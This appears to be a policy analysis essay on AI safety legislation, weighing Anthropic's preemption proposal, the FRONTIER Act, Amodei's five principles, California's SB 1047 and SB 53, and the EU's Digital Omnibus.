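Mowshowitz rejected the whole draft before he had found time to read it, relying on Bullock, Calvin and others for its contents. Most of his argument was about the bargain and its timing, which he could assess from a summary, though a summary would be a poor basis for judging the wording of a provision.

He thought Anthropic was offering preemption at the worst possible moment. Republicans would control Congress for only a few more months, and he had already warned that they might use that time to override important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement. The FRONTIER Act was a compromise from the summer. He argued that the evidence of danger had since become stronger and the politics more favorable, so there was no need to accept that compromise, let alone a weaker one.

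Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement that thezvi reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic has held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passes "a very strong federal standard." Even then, he wrote, preemption should be narrow, and the resulting national policy should be stronger and broader than what separate state laws could achieve. He said the draft included preemption because some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass a law that doesn't constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level.

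On this account, preemption is needed to win those members' votes. Many critics accept that preemption might be worth trading for something but argue that the draft offers too little in return. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would allow narrow preemption once a federal law met a list of minimum conditions. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had a similar test, wanting state rules to remain unless federal law was at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law, pointed out that the October draft was weaker than that proposal and, in places, than existing state laws. He said that by Anthropic's test, the draft should have contained no preemption.

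Cimino conceded part of this, saying Anthropic would revise the draft to clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. Cimino also agreed that the bar for blocking a model couldn't be so high that the government never used the power. Mowshowitz wasn't satisfied, because he thinks the government must be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterward.

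One of the two disagreements is about the provisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that existing state laws provide 10 points of protection. Calvin might think Anthropic's bundle would provide 8, while Anthropic might think it would provide 12. If Calvin is right, Congress should reject the bundle whatever the alternatives are.

Now suppose everyone agrees on 12, but a better federal law, worth 18 points, has a probability p of passing next year. If Congress waits, the expected protection is

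10(1 − p) + 18p = 10 + 8p,

which is more than 12 if p is above 25%. Someone who puts the chance at 40% should reject the bundle, and someone who puts it at 10% should accept it, although they agree about every provision. (The example leaves out any harm that a law passed now would have prevented in the meantime. Including it would raise the 25%.)

The value of p probably rose because of the midterm elections in November. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats will still have to bargain for the votes of at least four Republicans. They would need many more to override a veto, and AP notes in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the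 industry.

The elections also gave Democrats full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. People who want strict rules therefore have more to lose from preemption, because a federal law that stops states from acting could prevent more regulation than it would have a year ago.

### Floors and ceilings

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption," which would override state laws weaker than the federal law but keep those that protect people better. The full text isn't out yet.

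A federal floor would remove most of the trade. States could lose only rules weaker than the floor, so supporters of strict regulation would give up very little, and industry would gain very little. Technology companies want preemption mainly to avoid following dozens of different laws. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 passed. A floor would leave many of the differences between state laws in place, so the bundle might lose some of the votes that preemption was supposed to attract.

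It may also be hard to decide which law is stronger. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. California's SB 53, for example, gives companies 15 days to report a safety incident, while the federal FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours. The federal deadline is stricter, but a state rule with a longer deadline might cover more kinds of incident. If a court compared the laws as wholes, one strong provision could save several weak ones. If it compared them clause by clause, companies might have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules.

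### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, Amodei proposed a different package, writing that effective AI safety legislation should have "at least 5 central elements." Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarizes them. The table compares them with the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and its last column shows how each element depends on the others.

| Principle | Nearest provision in the FRONTIER Act | What else it needs |
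|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally | Published safety plans and regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Someone independent to check the assessments |
| Independent tests, with a government power to block unsafe models | Licensed evaluators and emergency orders | Good access to the models |
| Evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's | Access on request to records, staff and systems | A power to act on what they find |
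| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successors | None | Someone who can confirm that the company is waiting |
| Safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further | None, short of an emergency order | Tests that show whether a company has met them |

Congress would probably find the first three principles easiest to pass, because the FRONTIER Act already has similar provisions. If it passed only those, the government would know more about dangerous models and could stop one in an emergency, but the law would not slow development in ordinary times. A law with only the last two principles would be worse, because it would impose a wait and a set of thresholds, but officials would mostly have to rely on the companies' own claims that they were complying.

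Mowshowitz fears that companies could game the risk assessments, and he sees embedded evaluators as a partial answer. Most incomplete versions of the package would still be better than nothing, since a risk report that nobody checks properly is unlikely to make a model more dangerous. The main exception is a bill that enacts two or three of the principles but preempts state law on all five. It would remove some state rules without replacing them, the kind of partial reform that Lipsey and Lancaster warned about.

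Amodei's essay largely avoids that danger. It says a federal law should mainly set a floor, states should be free to go further in most areas, and companies that comply should still be liable when their carelessness hurts people. Mowshowitz, who had completely rejected Anthropic's October draft, strongly agreed with these points. He would even accept federal preemption on more ordinary subjects, such as deepfakes and the labeling of AI content.

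"At least five" describes what an effective law would need, but legislators may have to vote on a bill that contains only three. A legislator could consistently call such a bill inadequate and still support it, provided that it didn't make a better one less likely.

Some members of Congress think Amodei's package is too weak, even with all five measures together. Representative Greg Casar responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. They compare the package with a ban, while many of its supporters presumably compare it with companies' current voluntary commitments.

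### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut their models down and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and started planning for a public computing cluster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He couldn't veto only the parts he disliked, so the whistleblower protections failed along with everything else.

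A group of experts then wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach without endorsing or opposing any particular bill. A few months later Newsom signed SB 53. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* lists the law's main duties, which include publishing safety policies, disclosing risk analyses and reporting incidents. SB 53 kept the earlier bill's whistleblower protection and public computing cluster but dropped its shutdown requirement, audits and ban on unreasonably risky releases.

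SB 53, the narrower law, passed within a year of the SB 1047 veto, and Anthropic supported it. But this isn't a clean test of whether separating measures helps them pass, because SB 53 was also weaker. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. SB 53 also concentrates on those, so removing the heavier duties probably mattered more than his stated objection.

Splitting the bill also let other legislators take up the provisions that had been dropped. Illinois has since passed an audit requirement, and the FRONTIER Act provides for both audits and a power to halt models. But each provision must now pass separately, and a federal law could override the audit and disclosure rules before any state restores the rest.

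### The EU's Digital Omnibus

In 2026, the European Union instead combined a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, with a delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Both were part of the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk rules as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, which are 16 and 12 months later than the original ones. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026.

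The delay had to take effect before August 2, 2026, when the first high-risk rules would otherwise have applied. The amendment came into force on July 27. Legislators who wanted the ban but not the delay had little time to insist on separate laws, and voting against the final text would have meant voting against outlawing the apps.

The two measures hardly affect each other. A ban on apps that undress people in photographs works equally well whether or not employers have to document their hiring software, so the EU could have judged the measures separately.
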